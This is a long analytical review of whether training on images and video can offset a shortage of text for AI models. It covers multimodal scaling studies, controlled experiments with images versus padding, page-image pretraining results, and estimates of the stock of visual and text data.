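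A token count also doesn't show whether an image comes with text. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) kept the total amount of data fixed and changed how much of it was paired. In one experiment, a small network received an image of four digits and a recording of four spoken digits. One of its tasks was to add the last digit from each and give the final digit of the sum, which requires both the image and the recording. Adding unpaired examples never helped with this task. Performance stayed at chance until the network had trained on about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats.

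These were small classification tasks, so we can't infer anything about large language models from the thresholds. But the principle probably also applies to questions that require combining a picture with words. A model can learn different things from a billion tokens of uncaptioned video than from a billion tokens of captioned images, even though both take the same compute to process.

### How far the results reach

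Tong and colleagues report results for up to 10²¹ training operations. Wu and colleagues' largest run, with 3 billion active parameters and 325 billion tokens, took about 6 × 10²¹. Chen and colleagues estimate that Moonshot AI used about 10²⁵ operations to pretrain Kimi K2.5. That is about 10,000 times Tong and colleagues' maximum and 1,700 times Wu and colleagues' largest run.

Over such a wide range of budgets, small differences between exponents become large differences in the amount of data. For a budget 10,000 times larger, Tong and colleagues' data exponent of 0.64 for vision implies about 360 times more data, while an exponent of 0.38, the highest that Wu and colleagues found for multimodal data, implies only 33 times more. The 16.9% compute penalty is also uncertain at that scale. Wu and colleagues assumed that the floor and the exponent *β* are the same for every mixture, which makes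 the percentage the same at every budget. If either differs even slightly between mixtures, the penalty will rise or fall as models grow.

Shorter extrapolations have worked well. Shukor and colleagues predicted the losses of a model with 8 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest model used in their fit, with an average error of 0.6%. Khandelwal and colleagues tested their law on three new runs, including one with 12.6 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and eight of nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones. They also used the law to plan a model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, 100 times more than in any run used to fit the law. If text, vision and audio matter equally, the plan calls for 9.7 trillion text tokens and 2.6 passes over a trillion visual tokens. They present the plan as an example of the method and warn that the coefficients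 would change with other tokenizers, training objectives or data.

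## Does training on images and video improve language and reasoning?

Training on images and video improves visual tasks but has so far done little for language in general. In the best-controlled experiment, models trained with and without pictures predicted plain text equally well. The pictures did help with some spatial problems posed entirely in words, by about 4 points overall for the largest model at the end of training. The strongest evidence of a broader gain on text comes from training on images of scientific pages, which are mostly text.

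A developer who is running out of text needs data that improves the same abilities more text would, such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Images can replace the missing text only if they improve performance on text tasks, and only for the tasks that improve. Images that do no harm to language are safe to add, and they are worth having if they improve answers about pictures, but neither result makes up for the shortage of text.

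### The same captions with and without pictures

Image data usually comes with captions or articles, so training on it also adds text. *More Than Seeing* separates the effect of the images from that of the extra text by comparing pairs of models trained on the same words in the same order. One model in each pair gets the images, as vectors computed from their patches. The other gets the same empty padding vector in place of each image vector. The sequences are therefore the same length, so both models use the same amount of compute. Both are trained only to predict text.

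The researchers trained six such pairs from scratch, ranging from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. A consistent difference within the pairs must come from the content of the images. But the researchers trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

They measured the effect as the relative increase in loss when the model has padding instead of images:

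gap = (*L*₍padding₎ − *L*₍images₎) / *L*₍images₎.

If the loss is 2.00 with images and 2.10 with padding, the gap is 0.05, or 5%.

On plain text, the gap averaged −0.006%. The fitted loss curves approached almost the same minimum, 1.829 and 1.831, and fell at the same rate. By this measure, training on images did not substitute for any training on text.

Test scores also show little overall difference. On 15 language benchmarks, the largest model averaged 46.3% with images and 45.8% with padding, and the difference was under a point at every other model size. Neither version did better on every benchmark. With images, the largest model scored 4.3 points higher on a test of social commonsense but 4.2 points lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. In mathematics, it scored 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and was level on the harder MATH benchmark.

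On text that accompanies images, the gap was 3.35% at the smallest compute budget and 8.09% at the largest. Some gap is inevitable, because a caption is easier to predict for a model that has the picture. It is more informative that the gap grew with *C*, the compute spent on multimodal tokens, roughly as

gap ≈ 4.64 × 10⁻⁷ × *C*^0.256.

For 10²⁰ operations, *C*^0.256 is about 132,000, which gives a gap of 0.061, or 6.1%. Using ten times as much compute multiplies the gap by 10^0.256, or 1.8. In a separate fit, ten times as much data doubles the gap, while ten times as many parameters multiplies it by 1.6.

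So models make better use of pictures as they grow and train on more of them. The gap will probably level off well before it reaches the 116% that the formula gives at 10²⁵ operations, because a model can guess much of a caption from its other words. A gap of 116% would mean that removing the pictures more than doubles the loss.

A lower loss on captions is a gain on a visual task. The models with padding had no pictures during training or when the researchers measured the loss, so the gap doesn't show whether the other models learned anything from the pictures that helps when no pictures are present.

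### Spatial problems in words

To find out, the researchers gave the same models text-only spatial problems from 15 benchmarks in six groups. The largest model scored 44.3% when trained with images and 39.9% when trained with padding. The table shows its gains from images in percentage points, both averaged over 13 checkpoints (versions saved during training) and at the end.

| Group | Example of a task | Average gain during training | Gain at the end |
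|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planning | listing the moves that build a tower of blocks | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Navigation | finding a way through a maze written as text | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Localisation | finding an object in a described scene | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Spatial relations | working out where one object is relative to another | within 0.6 of zero | 2.8 |
| Geometry | naming a shape from its coordinates | within 0.6 of zero | 4.1 |
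| Physical commonsense | choosing a practical way to do an everyday task | within 0.6 of zero | 3.7 |

The averages are a better guide than the final scores, which depend heavily on when training stops. For example, the tower-building score of the model with padding rose from 5.9% to 21.0% over the last 25 billion tokens. Across all six groups, the average gain during training was 1.9 points, less than half the final gain of 4.4, and at three of the 13 checkpoints there was no gain. The gain didn't grow steadily with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, it was 0.3, 3.6, 0.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 4.4 points.

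The gains in planning, navigation and localisation are more convincing because they lasted through most of training. On tower building, the model trained with images was ahead at 12 of the 13 checkpoints. These tasks require keeping track of where several things are, often while they move. The researchers suggest that a model can solve more of the geometry and physical commonsense questions using rules and facts learned from text, but they don't claim to have established the mechanism.

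One tower problem starts with ten blocks on a table and asks for the actions that stack them in a given order. The model trained with images wrote all 18 actions correctly, while the one trained with padding wrote six legal actions and stopped. Of the padding model's legal plans that missed the goal, 73% were too short to reach it, compared with 44% of the image model's. But the image model also attempted impossible moves about twice as often, in 882 of 1,964 answers versus 427 for the padding model. Some of its advantage may therefore come from writing longer plans rather than from tracking the blocks' positions more accurately.

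An earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues had a similar result. When they added multimodal data to a fixed amount of text, average scores on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, but text-only scores on mazes and maps rose, and rose more in bigger models. The added data included captions and articles, so the extra text could have caused these gains. But in *More Than Seeing*, both models read the same captions, and at the largest size the model with images still scored 4.4 points higher on the mazes and 1.3 points higher on the maps. The images themselves therefore seem to account for part of the gain.

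### Captions, video and plain colours

The kind of visual data affects whether training on it interferes with language. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens, then measured perplexity on held-out web text. The model with added uncaptioned video did slightly better than the text-only model. The model with captioned images did worst. A mixture of video, captioned images and clips labelled with camera movements was slightly worse than text alone.

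On a second collection of text that was less like the training data, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone. So even the favourable video result is closer to showing no harm than to showing a gain, especially since the model trained with video processed about twice as many tokens.

The harm from captioned images seems to come from the captions. Tong and colleagues compared three sources of captions and found that those least like ordinary web text generally did more damage to text performance. Three is a small number of sources, but the explanation fits the padding experiment, in which both models had the same captions and the pictures made no difference to performance on plain text.

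*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, gives a reason to doubt that video could teach a model something about the world that improves its language. The researchers trained models on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion visual tokens, which ranged from blank coloured squares to real photographs. The models mostly learned to generate these images. The table shows the change in text perplexity compared with training on the text alone. Negative numbers are improvements.

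| Visual data | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Images of a single solid colour | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video clips | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

A solid green square contains no information about physics or geometry, yet training on such images helped language more than training on video or photographs. A small improvement in perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned about the world from images or video. Video made perplexity worse here and better in Tong and colleagues' experiment, but both effects are small and the August study used a single random seed, so the difference could be chance.

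The network's design had a larger effect than the choice between video and photographs. When text and solid-colour images shared the whole network, perplexity rose by 0.272. It fell by 0.211 when they had separate feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token on its own. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of data compete for the same parameters when they share these layers.

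### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

The same study also measured transfer in each direction by holding one kind of data at 50 billion tokens and adding up to 200 billion tokens of another.

| Data added | Language | Answering questions about images | Generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | better in every category | better |
| Images for captioning | slightly worse | – | much better |
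| Images to generate | little change | little change | – |

The captioning experiment comes closest to the situation of a developer without enough text. A model trained on only 50 billion text tokens still had plenty to learn about language, but adding 200 billion tokens of images with captions made its language scores slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to how much the captions differ from ordinary text. Other visual data might do better, but this result is evidence against the idea that captioned images can make up for a general shortage of text.

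Another experiment kept the total at a trillion tokens and varied the share of text, with the rest split evenly between learning to caption images and to generate them.

| Share of text | Accuracy on language tests | Average score on visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.9% | 32.7 |
| 30% | 45.0% | 35.0 |
| 50% | 46.6% | 37.0 |
| 70% | 47.0% | 38.1 |
| 90% | 48.1% | 35.8 |

Cutting text from 900 billion to 500 billion tokens lowered scores on the language tests by 1.5 points, and cutting it to 100 billion lowered them by another 4.7. The first drop is small partly because extra text has diminishing returns, so it doesn't show that the images made up for the missing text.

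More surprisingly, the model with 90% text beat the one with 10% text on visual questions, although it had trained on only a ninth as much visual data. Models can answer some of these questions without the picture, which favours a model trained on more text. But the model with 90% text also scored higher, by 46.3 to 42.9, on the questions chosen to test perception itself.

Tong and colleagues found that training on other kinds of data also helps models answer visual questions. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of visual question answering, and others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or plain text. All the mixed models scored higher than the first, even the one given unlabeled video. Variety probably explains part of this, because after 20 billion tokens of question answering, another 80 billion may add little.

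Video was especially useful for robot navigation, where the model predicts what a camera will see after a movement. A model trained on 50 billion navigation tokens and 50 billion video tokens beat one trained on 100 billion navigation tokens. When the researchers fixed the total at 200 billion tokens, 1% navigation data was enough for competitive performance, and a larger share brought negligible gains. These results are good reasons to train on video, but they show gains on visual tasks rather than on text.

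### What image generation leaves behind

Learning to generate images had little effect on standard test scores, but an experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* suggests that it teaches models something they can't yet use. The researchers built simple scenes of coloured objects and removed one concept, such as yellow, from all captions and questions. The model still learned to draw yellow objects from written instructions.

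This model couldn't answer questions about yellow objects any better than a model that had never seen the colour. But it learned much faster once the researchers added such questions to the training. Across the colours and shapes they tested, its average accuracy during this learning was 13 to 27 points higher than that of a model without the earlier experience. The network contained useful visual information that it hadn't learned to use in answers, as with the block counts that probes could recover but the language model couldn't report.

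The study also offers evidence on whether models get visual data too late. The longer a model trained on text alone first, the lower its visual scores, but models that started visual training later also got less of it overall. In a separate experiment, all models got the same amount of visual training, and those with a longer text-only phase directed less attention to image tokens, which the researchers call "vision laziness".

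Delaying the visual data had only a small effect on test scores when the total amount stayed the same. The researchers trained two models with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and gave one of them no visual data for the first 60% of training. That model averaged 40.7 on visual questions, compared with 41.4 for the other, and its language accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 52.9%. Early training on images looks worthwhile, but a difference of this size would explain very little of the 40-point gap between models and people on everyday scenes.

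### Evidence of larger gains on text

Some experiments have found larger benefits for text. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a small model had to look up properties of objects in a list. After training on text lists of up to eight objects, it averaged 37.2% on longer lists. Training that also included images of objects such as coloured shapes raised this to 69.5%. Adding meaningless tokens to get the model used to longer inputs produced only part of the gain.

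This task is artificial, but it resembles one of the tests on which images helped most in *More Than Seeing*. On questions about coloured objects described in words, the largest model scored 54.9% after training with images and 39.6% after training with padding. Images may teach models to keep track of which property belongs to which object, a skill that also matters in text.

Comparisons between existing language models and their vision-trained versions give mixed results:

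- *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compared seven pairs on text questions about categories, such as whether a cat is an animal. Several vision-trained versions did better, apparently because they made better use of knowledge they already had.
- *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found a loss. LLaVA, an early late-fusion model, did consistently worse on text-only knowledge and science questions than Vicuna, the language model inside it.
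- *A Failure of Imagination* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 and Mistral models on counting shapes from the coordinates of their lines. Vision training left no more visual structure in the models' representations of text. An additional training step that aligned those representations with visual ones did improve the text scores.

The vision-trained models had also trained on more text, such as captions and instructions, so the images may not have caused either the gains or the losses.

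The strongest evidence comes from *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which continued training existing models on scientific PDFs in two ways. One version of each model trained on text extracted from the pages, about 80 billion tokens. The other trained on images of the same pages, about 20 billion visual tokens after blank areas were removed, and learned to predict the encoder's vector for the next patch of the page. Both versions also trained on the same 100 billion tokens of other text and then received the same fine-tuning.

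The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 on benchmarks that contain only text.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 82.3% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.8% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.6% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.4% | 15.7% | 16.7% |

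Training on page images beat training on extracted text in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, by 1.7 points on average. Two of the four models were pure language models, so the benefit doesn't depend on starting with a model that can already process images. The two methods did about equally well on material that was mostly plain text. The advantage of page images grew with the number of figures, equations and tables, which text extraction often garbles or drops.

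The comparison lacks a third model, trained only on the other 100 billion text tokens and no PDFs, which would show how much the page images added. The extracted text may have contained enough errors to be useless or even harmful, and Qwen3.5's score on GPQA Diamond did fall after training on it. If the text was that bad, training on page images could give better results just by avoiding it, even if the images taught the model little.

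If the gain holds up, the method improves performance on text with a quarter as many tokens. But a page of a physics paper is mostly writing, laid out to explain something. Zhang and colleagues didn't test photographs or video, and they leave open whether the method would work on them. For now, their result supports training on scanned papers and textbooks, where a developer may get more from images of the pages than from the extracted text.

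## How much would images and video add to the supply of training data?

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the supply of training data was about 500 trillion text tokens and 440 trillion visual tokens. If visual tokens were as useful for training as text tokens, adding them would nearly double the supply and allow a training run about 3.5 times larger. If they were a tenth as useful, the largest run would grow by only about 20%. The visual count is very uncertain because it depends on how many tokens are used to represent each picture. In the best-controlled experiment, visual tokens had close to zero value for predicting plain text, so ordinary pictures would do little to relieve a shortage of text.

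### Counting text, photographs and video

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates the stock of public text from the size of Google's index. It puts the index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

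Much web text is too poor to use. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) think developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse, and can repeat the good part several times. In a summary of their revised paper, they put the effective stock, adjusted for quality and repetition, at 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The AI Index Report 2026 still cites those years, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

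Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to AI scaling rounds the text to 500 trillion tokens and adds two visual stocks:

- People take about a trillion photographs a year, which suggests a stock of around 10 trillion images.
- YouTube has about 14 billion videos with an average length of 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds, which suggests around 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet.

At 22 tokens per image and per second of video, this comes to 440 trillion visual tokens, which the study rounds to 400 trillion.

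Both counts are rough. Many photographs presumably never leave a phone or a private account. The video count depends on how much video exists outside YouTube, which accounts for about 7% of internet traffic. Epoch AI takes this share as a sign that the total isn't much larger than YouTube. Villalobos and colleagues instead assume that YouTube also holds 7% of all video, so the total is 14 times larger than YouTube. That would be 140 trillion seconds of video, or about 3.3 quadrillion visual tokens, more than six times the number of text tokens. But traffic is a poor guide to the amount of content, because a popular film is counted again each time somebody streams it.

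Villalobos and colleagues' total for video, 1.35 quadrillion tokens, doesn't match their inputs either. Ten years of YouTube uploads at 500 hours per minute come to about 9.5 trillion seconds. At their 30 tokens per second, that is about 280 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. Their assumptions imply a total for all video of about 4 quadrillion.

Epoch AI's study also says that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training, but its notes don't show how it reached that figure. Adding 440 trillion visual tokens to 500 trillion text tokens gives 1.9 times as much data, and including audio raises this to at most 2.1 times. A tripling is consistent with the study's looser statement that images and video might each contribute as much as text. Three times as much data would allow a training run nine times larger, close to the study's "ten times larger".

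Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, raises the possible increase to "10x or more", if existing ways of turning media into tokens are a fair guide. The report doesn't show the calculation. With the same 20 trillion images and seconds of video, a tenfold increase would require about 225 tokens per image or second. A different assumption about that number could therefore account for the entire revision.

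### Forty trillion tokens or twenty quadrillion

The table applies five token counts to the same 20 trillion images and seconds of video.

| Tokens per image or second | Basis | Total visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Epoch AI's lower bound | 40 trillion |
| 22 | Epoch AI's central guess | 440 trillion |
| 30 | Villalobos and colleagues' middle estimate | 600 trillion |
| 256 | one video frame in Tong and colleagues' raw-pixel model | 5.1 quadrillion |
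| 1,024 | Chameleon, an earlier model from Meta | 20.5 quadrillion |

The central guess is based on an unusually compact image tokeniser, which encodes a picture of 256 by 256 pixels as 32 tokens. Each token comes from a list of 2¹¹, so it can carry at most 11 bits of information. Text models typically use a list of about 2¹⁶ tokens, so each text token can carry up to about 16 bits. At that rate, the picture is equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens.

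This leaves 352 bits, or 44 bytes, for a whole picture. A program that has learned what pictures usually look like can reconstruct a plausible image from that much data, but 44 bytes can't record where each of 106 coloured rings is. A tokeniser this compact discards much of the detail needed to answer the hardest visual questions. At the other extreme, 1,024 tokens per picture probably contain a lot of repetition.

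Common text tokenisers all average between 2 and 5 characters per token, so text has no comparable problem. An image tokeniser also affects what the model has to learn. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes the tokeniser as defining the "visual language" that a model must learn and align with text. The study continues training a Qwen3 language model on images and tracks how the choice of tokeniser affects the model's errors on text, on images, and in converting between the two.

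Counting each second of video as a separate photograph is generous, because neighbouring frames are so similar. Epoch AI uses file sizes to estimate the difference. An hour of high-definition video takes about 1 gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes per second, while a high-resolution photograph takes about 2 megabytes. If information were proportional to file size, a second of video would contain about a seventh as much as a photograph, and the total would fall from 440 trillion to about 250 trillion tokens.

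Allowing for all these uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens would be available by 2030. It illustrates the top of the range as follows:

1. Start with 2 quadrillion text tokens and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion.
2. Let the stock double by 2030, to 12 quadrillion.
3. Remove 80% as poor quality, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
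4. Train on the rest ten times, which gives 24 quadrillion, or roughly 20.

The last step overestimates the supply if Khandelwal and colleagues are right that repeating visual data any number of times is worth no more than one extra pass. The visual data would then count for 3.2 quadrillion tokens instead of 16, and the total would be about 11 quadrillion.

### What is a visual token worth?

If the text-equivalent value *v* is 0.1, ten visual tokens improve a model as much as one text token on the chosen measure. With Epoch AI's central figures, the effect of *v* on the largest compute-optimal training run is easy to work out:

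1. Training takes *C* = 6*ND* operations. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, *N* = *D*/20, so *C* = 0.3*D*².
2. For 500 trillion text tokens, *C* is 7.5 × 10²⁸ operations.
3. Adding 440 trillion visual tokens raises the effective amount of data, in trillions of text tokens, to 500 + 440*v*. The largest run therefore grows by a factor of ((500 + 440*v*)/500)².

The table's last column shows how long the extra data would last if training compute kept growing fourfold per year, the trend Epoch AI reported in 2024.

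| *v* | Effective data (trillion tokens) | Size of largest run, compared with text alone | Extra time before data runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 | 3.5 times | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 720 | 2.1 times | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 544 | 1.2 times | 6 weeks |
| 0 | 500 | the same | none |

Even if a visual token were worth a full text token, all the images and video in the central estimate would postpone a shortage by less than a year. Growing training runs would quickly use up any one-off addition of this size.

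The formula describes how much effective data images and video would add, but not how much compute it would take to train on them. At *v* = 0.1, a developer has to process 440 trillion visual tokens to get the benefit of 44 trillion text tokens. For a model of fixed size, adding these visual tokens increases compute by 88% and effective data by 9%.

The value of *v* also has to change with the tokeniser. If a picture is worth 22 text tokens, *v* is 1 at 22 tokens per picture and about 0.02 at 1,024, unless the model learns something from the extra detail. Keeping *v* at 1 with 1,024 tokens per picture would imply that the largest run could grow about 1,760-fold.

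The experiments on language and training costs imply very different values of *v* for different abilities.

| Visual data | Ability measured | Implied *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Images, with the captions held fixed | predicting plain text | about 0 |
| Images that the model also learns to predict | predicting plain text | about −0.5 |
| Images, with the captions held fixed | spatial problems in words | probably positive, size unknown |
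| Images of scientific pages | science and mathematics in text | at least 4, compared with text extracted from the same pages |

The first and third rows come from *More Than Seeing*. To turn its gain on spatial problems into a value of *v*, researchers would have to measure how much extra text produces the same gain. Wu and colleagues also kept the amount of text fixed, so that amount can't be calculated from their comparison either.

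The negative value comes from Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, in which 100 billion visual tokens cancel the effect of 51 billion text tokens. A developer who cared only about text would leave such images out, so the images wouldn't reduce the size of the largest useful training run.

The value of 4 comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that a model trained on 20 billion visual tokens from page images did better than one trained on 80 billion tokens of extracted text. Errors in the extracted text may account for much of this advantage. Scanned pages are also a small part of the world's images, and 4 would be far too high for holiday photographs.

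For visual questions, *v* depends on what the model has already learned. In the trillion-token experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, scores on these questions were highest when about 70% of the tokens were text. Near that mixture, replacing a few text tokens with visual ones makes little difference, so *v* is about 1. With much less text, adding a text token helped more than adding a visual one, even though the questions were about pictures. At 90% text, adding a visual token helped more.

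### Is video the next large resource?

Tong and colleagues call pure video a "strategic resource" for the next generation of models. They argue that developers have used very little of the available unlabelled video and can add it to training without harming a model's language ability. They also expect that general models trained on how the world looks and moves will develop an internal model of physical reality.

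Experiments by Tong and colleagues show useful gains on visual tasks and little harm to language, but no clear improvement in language. So the main reason to train on video is to teach abilities that models learn poorly from text. Tong and colleagues also cite the shortage of text, but that is a much weaker reason.

If vision needs as much data as Tong and colleagues' scaling laws imply, large models could use up a good part of the supply. If a model with 1 billion parameters does best with equal numbers of visual and text tokens, a model with a trillion parameters would need 51 times as many visual tokens as text tokens. At 20 text tokens per parameter, that is about a quadrillion visual tokens. With 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second, this comes to 4 trillion seconds of video, or 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole internet. The factor of 51 is very uncertain, but it shows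 that the existing stock is not "endless".

However, new video is easy to make. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that these could record 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video in a year, thousands of times more than YouTube holds. Text is much harder to produce on purpose. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Very little would happen in most of the extra video, so the limit would be how much a model can learn from it.

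Epoch AI's researchers have been more cautious than Tong and colleagues. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the stocks of images and video are too small to prevent a shortage of data. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected multimodal data to contribute moderately and warned that it might do little for reasoning. The tenfold increase in the 2025 report depends on training that improves valuable abilities correspondingly.

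The disagreement is partly about which abilities matter. A company that builds robots, or assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen, needs models with visual skills whether or not text is scarce. For that company, training on video can be worthwhile even if *v* is zero for plain text.

### How much visual data developers use

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that images make up 10% to 40% of the training data for multimodal models, citing 37% for Chameleon, 17% for Alibaba's Qwen-VL and an alleged 15% for GPT-4. These models are old, so their shares are a weak guide to what the leading developers use now. The 2025 report says developers increasingly train general-purpose models on images, video and audio, but gives no newer shares. Recent research models have used similar or higher shares. Multimodal tokens made up 23% of the training data in *More Than Seeing* and half of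 it in Tong and colleagues' main comparison of data mixtures.

At shares like these, developers would not run out of images. A model trained on 500 trillion text tokens with Chameleon's 37% visual share would also need about 290 trillion visual tokens. At 1,024 tokens per image, that is roughly 290 billion images, less than 3% of the estimated stock. Developers would have to raise the visual share well above half before visual data could add much to the total. They could do so at any time, so the low shares in older models suggest that developers weren't limited by supply.

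A percentage of tokens can also mislead. If Chameleon had used 22 tokens per image instead of 1,024, the same images would have made up only about 1% of its training tokens. The multimodal tokens in *More Than Seeing* include the text around the images, so its 23% overstates the images' share.

### Do weak scores mean that visual data is worth little?

The best models still answer only about half the questions on everyday scenes correctly, even after training on very large numbers of images. This could mean that more images won't help much, or that models have had too little visual training. Epoch AI's 2025 report leans towards the second explanation, noting that models perform worse than humans on visual questions that are simpler than the text questions they can answer. Epoch AI expects developers to add much more multimodal data in the near term but is unsure whether they will continue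 after that.

A score shows what a model can do now, which can be a poor guide to how much it would improve with more data. In 2019, GPT-2 could produce only rudimentary text, but more text proved very useful for training later models. Scores can also rise quickly while the available images stay the same, as they did on BabyVision.

A weak score can be poor evidence of its cause. Suppose "visual data teaches little" and "models have had too little visual training" start out equally likely, and that weak scores would occur 95% of the time if the first were true and 85% if the second were. Weak scores then shift the odds only from 50:50 to about 53:47. These percentages are made up, but any two explanations that both predict weak scores will give a similar result.

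The warning is more persuasive given how much data models have already seen. Large collections of web captions contain millions of mentions of numbers, and models trained on them still count badly. If models learned so little about counting from the first two billion pictures, they will probably learn less from another two billion of the same kind, as Kamath and colleagues' estimates also suggest.

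Weak counting by models trained on pictures with ordinary captions is little evidence of how valuable pictures are in general. Training on just 800 objects with exact counts made a model far better at counting coloured blocks, so weak counting may be a reason to label pictures better.

The more optimistic reading is also incomplete. If more visual training brought models up to human level on everyday scenes, that would show it was valuable for visual questions, but it could still add nothing in mathematics or general knowledge. A developer who was short of text would still be short of it. For the same reason, weak visual scores don't rule out a benefit for language. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, page images improved text scores even though the problem of counting hadn't been solved.

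Measuring how much images and video would add requires a training experiment for each ability. Researchers would train one series of models with more ordinary text and another with more visual data, holding the amount of caption text fixed, then compare how many tokens each series needs for the same gain.

### Other ways around a shortage of text

A developer can get some text from video by transcribing the speech, without training on the pictures. People speak at 100 to 160 words per minute, and Epoch AI uses a rate of about 3 tokens per second for transcribed speech. If all 10 trillion seconds of video contained speech, transcripts would provide 30 trillion tokens, equal to 6% of the stock of text. The largest training run could then be about 12% larger, the same gain as from training on all the images and video at *v* = 0.07. Much video has no speech, so the real gain would be smaller.

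Podcast transcripts would add little. The Podcast Index lists 143 million episodes, which come to roughly a trillion tokens at 40 minutes each. (Epoch AI's note on the 30 million podcasts recorded in one year gives 2.7 billion tokens, but multiplying its inputs gives 54 billion.) Audio looks more plentiful if a model trains on the sound itself. A compressed recording takes up to 1,500 bits per second, equivalent to about 94 text tokens. At that rate, Epoch AI's 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of audio come to 50 to 100 trillion tokens. Transcripts of the same recordings would provide at most 3 trillion.

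Text written by AI models could add far more than images and video. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training repeatedly on such synthetic text can make a model's output more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic text works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding.

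Epoch AI estimates that generating good synthetic data would roughly double the cost of training:

1. Take a model with *N* parameters and use it to write data for a new model trained with ten times the compute. The new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters.
2. Producing one token takes about 2*N* operations. Epoch AI assumes that the model has to spend ten times as much on step-by-step reasoning to write at the level of the new model, which makes 20*N*.
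3. Training the new model on that token takes 6 × 3.2*N*, or about 19*N*.

Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it. That is a lot of compute, but it produces text on the subjects where the developer wants the model to improve. The estimate is speculative, and imperfect checking could limit the quality of the text no matter how much compute the developer uses.

Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems. For mathematics and coding, generating data this way addresses a data shortage more directly than training on photographs does.

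A developer who runs out of text can also keep enlarging the model. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could be equivalent to scaling up compute-optimal training by up to 100 times, but would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. The gains would eventually level off.

Better algorithms reduce the need for both compute and data. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 per year. At that rate, 16 months of algorithmic progress would improve performance as much as the 3.5-fold larger run that visual data allows at *v* = 1. At *v* = 0.1, the gain from visual data would equal about two months of progress. The estimate is uncertain, and only part of the improvement comes from using data more efficiently.

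How soon text runs out also depends on how much of it each training run uses. A run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly twice as many as in the largest runs that Epoch AI knew of in 2024, needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. With ten times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute would use only about 58 trillion, a fifth of the estimated effective stock of text. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 summary of its report, expected public text to last until at least 2027. If leading models can keep improving with runs of this size, public text could last considerably longer, although the best text on a particular subject may run out much sooner.
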